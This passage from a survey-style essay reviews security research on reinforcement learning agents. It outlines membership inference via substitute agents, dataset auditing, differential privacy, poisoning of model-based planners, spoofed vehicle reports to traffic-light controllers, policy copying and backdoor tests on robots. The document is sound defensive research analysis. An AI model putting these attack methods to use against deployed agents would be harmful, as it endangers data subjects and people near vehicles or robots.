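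Behzadan and Hsu had already suggested that an agent could choose at random among actions that are nearly as good as the best. They did not test the idea, and the inequality in their published algorithm is reversed, so it would add only actions whose loss exceeds the permitted limit.

### Working out what trained an agent

A membership inference attack reveals whether a particular record was used to train an agent, unlike copying, which reveals what the agent does. Lei and colleagues gave the example of RL for medical treatment, which needs patients' health data. If an agent learned only from patients with a certain disease, proof that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

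*Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) had already demonstrated membership inference against RL when Demontis and colleagues presented it as a subject for future research. The attacker sees only the trained agent's behaviour. To learn how training data affects behaviour, the attacker trains substitute agents on known data and pairs each agent's behaviour with trajectories (recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards). Half of the pairs contain a trajectory that was used to train the agent, and half contain one that was not. The attacker trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of pair, then applies it to the victim.

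In three simulated control tasks, the classifier correctly classified more than 84% of single trajectories and more than 97% of groups. It was more accurate when each trajectory's steps stayed in order and when the agent had collected more reward in training. The attacker needs a way to collect similar data and train similar agents, which an outsider may not have.

An accuracy of 84% would also mislead an attacker looking for rare records. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate trajectories were in the training data, and the classifier mislabelled 16% of those and 16% of the rest. It would correctly flag about 8 trajectories and wrongly flag about 158.

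Data owners can use much the same test to catch people who train agents on their data without permission. *ORL-AUDITOR* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents one for agents that learn from stored data. The owner trains several agents on the dataset, and a separate network that estimates the total reward each action would bring. The owner gives the suspect agent situations from the dataset and scores its actions with that network. If the scores are statistically similar to those of the owner's agents, the suspect probably learned from the same data.

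The audit was more than 95% accurate, with false positive rates below 2.88%. Nine comparison agents were enough for an accuracy above 90%. When Du and colleagues tried to evade the audit with known defences against membership inference, its accuracy stayed above 85%. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to actions between −1 and 1, which made stolen data harder to detect but made the suspect perform worse. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) examines the same question for RLVR, the training method in which a program checks a model's answers.

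The main defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to whole trajectories. In its usual form, the guarantee covers any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one trajectory, and any set of policies S:

P(training on D gives a policy in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a policy in S) + δ

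*PrivORL* (2025) uses differential privacy to produce synthetic datasets for offline RL. A claim of differential privacy means little without the value of ε. If δ is 0 and an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's trajectory was in the data, then with ε = 1 the attacker can never become more than e/(1 + e), or 73%, certain that it was. With ε = 5 the limit is 99.3%, which is almost no protection.

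Attackers may also want to learn about an agent's environment. Lei and colleagues describe a 2019 attack by Pan and co-authors that inferred such information from the environment's transition probabilities. Some privacy research therefore existed when Demontis and colleagues wrote their survey, though not much.

### Agents that plan with a learned model

Some agents plan by estimating how the world responds to each action. Suppose a delivery robot has recorded 20 safe crossings of a bridge, and an attacker adds two false records in which the bridge collapses, each with a penalty of 100. The robot now estimates the average penalty for a crossing at 100 × 2/22, or about 9, so it will take any detour that adds a smaller penalty than that. The two false records affect every route over the bridge, including routes the robot has never driven.

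Demontis and colleagues found very few attacks on model-based agents. They mark four attack papers as model-based, but in two of them the model belongs to the attacker. These are Rakhsha and co-authors' 2021 attack on unknown learners and Lin and co-authors' method of using video prediction to lure an agent to a chosen state. They also leave out Ma and co-authors' 2019 attack on stored data, whose victim estimates transition probabilities and then plans. Huang and colleagues describe that victim as model-based.

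With these corrections, three papers in the table attack agents that model their environment: Ma's, Rakhsha's 2020 paper and Liu and Lai's 2021 paper. None attacks a neural network that has learned to predict a complex world. *BadWAM*, from 2026, comes closer because its victim predicts the future. However, the attack did not target those predictions, so the paper doesn't show what an attacker could gain by corrupting them.

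KataGo also plans ahead, and attackers have beaten it, but it is programmed with the rules of Go and does not have to learn a model of how the board will change. Defences for agents with learned models are even rarer than attacks on them. Demontis and colleagues found one, by Bhardwaj and co-authors.

### Several agents and attackers with little knowledge

In research on multi-agent systems, defences lag behind attacks. Demontis and colleagues also found that none of the defences for these systems was designed to scale efficiently with the number of agents. A defence that checks every pair of agents would make 45 checks for 10 agents and 4,950 for 100.

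They are particularly concerned about cooperative driving, in which vehicles share information to keep traffic moving. In an attack by Qu and co-authors, for example, colluding vehicles report duplicates of themselves to an RL system that controls traffic lights. The system detects a queue that does not exist and gives them priority. The attackers only need to be able to send false reports and do not need access to the system's network.

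Black-box attacks have also advanced, partly because attackers can copy the victim first. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes Zhang and co-authors' Robust Sarsa attack, which learns only the victim's action values from records of its behaviour, so that white-box methods can then use them. But Demontis and colleagues found that only a minority of attacks work in realistic black-box conditions, which makes it hard to judge the danger to commercial cars, whose software is secret.

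### Tests on robots and cars

Demontis and colleagues say that most attacks relevant to driving have not been tested on actual cars, and that no defence has. They do not record which experiments used real hardware, so we cannot count them from their tables. Some attacks could work physically but have been tested only in simulation. For example, Boloor and colleagues' attack requires only painting lines on a road, but they tested it on a simulated road.

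The backdoor tests on a TurtleBot3 in 2026 are the clearest recent exception. They show why such tests matter, since an attack that always succeeded in simulation usually failed on the robot.

Cost is one obstacle to testing on real autonomous vehicles. Demontis and colleagues put the price of one at well over $20,000, more than most research laboratories can afford. Experiments on public roads would also endanger other people. Cost does not explain the lack of tests on small robots, however, which are far cheaper.

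Researchers can use simulators to answer some practical questions, such as whether a defence slows a car's responses too much. Demontis and colleagues mention CARLA, a driving simulator that can repeat the same traffic scenes and measure collisions. They warn that it simplifies sensors and vehicle dynamics, and recommend also testing real hardware connected to a simulated world.

### No common yardstick

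CARLA simulates roads and traffic, but it does not specify which agent to attack, how much an attacker may change or what counts as success. Research on sensing comes closest to having a shared benchmark, because several papers on defences use the same four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant) and some of the same attacks. However, undefended agents score differently from paper to paper, so differences between defences may come partly from how each team trained its agents.

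Limits on attackers also vary. Many sensing attacks cap the change to each pixel, but the cap differs from paper to paper, and SHIFT has none. Behzadan and Hsu instead counted how many observations the attacker altered. A defence may therefore look strong by one of these measures and weak by another.

Few researchers repeat each other's experiments, and when they do, the results can conflict, as in two teams' 2026 tests of backdoor defences on Breakout.

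Demontis and colleagues propose reporting collisions, near misses and traffic violations alongside general measures such as lost reward. For defences, they add false alarms, delays and resistance to attackers who adapt. This would make papers more informative, but a fair comparison would also require teams to attack the same trained agents. Any fixed set of attacks would become outdated. Sensing defences, for example, failed against newer attacks.

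### Have attackers targeted real systems?

None of the studies and surveys discussed here documents a malicious attack on an RL system in ordinary use. The real incidents that Huang and colleagues cite, the SolarWinds breach and ransomware attacks on US gas pipelines, targeted conventional computer systems. Their examples of attacks on RL systems, such as terrorists making drones crash into a crowd, are hypothetical.

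The closest case is probably the attack on a KataGo bot on a public server. The bot was a working system outside a laboratory, but the only harm was that it lost games of Go.

This is weak evidence that real attacks are rare, because most of these papers design or classify attacks and do not search incident records. A company may also keep an attack secret or fail to recognise it. If a car crashes after misreading road markings, investigators may not know whether someone designed the markings to mislead it, or whether the part that failed was trained with RL.

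Vehicle safety standards could require companies to look for such attacks. Demontis and colleagues found that ISO/PAS 8800, the first standard to extend vehicle safety engineering to AI components, mainly concerns accidental failures, such as those caused by poor training data. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity but not weaknesses specific to AI.

### Does every gap need filling?

A category in a taxonomy may be empty because nobody would bother to carry out the attack it describes, as may be true of some attacks on actuators. Policy copying may also be less of a threat than ordinary theft, since an employee who takes the model itself has no need to imitate it. Du and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by the software company Biscom in which 25% of respondents admitted taking valuable data when they left a job.

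Filling gaps early matters because attackers can choose whichever route nobody has defended. A weakness is also easier to fix before a system is in wide use, and Demontis and colleagues say that companies including Waymo and Tesla use RL in their cars. The Go results also show that testing can reveal failures nobody suspected.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different gaps. Jamming deserves attention wherever an agent depends on a remote sensor, because the attacker only has to interrupt a signal. Theft of training data is already a practical problem for its owners. Attacks on learned world models are worth studying more because of how the models may be used in future, and will deserve more attention if robots come to rely on them. Tests on real machines are the most urgent, because without them researchers cannot tell which of the other gaps an attacker could exploit.
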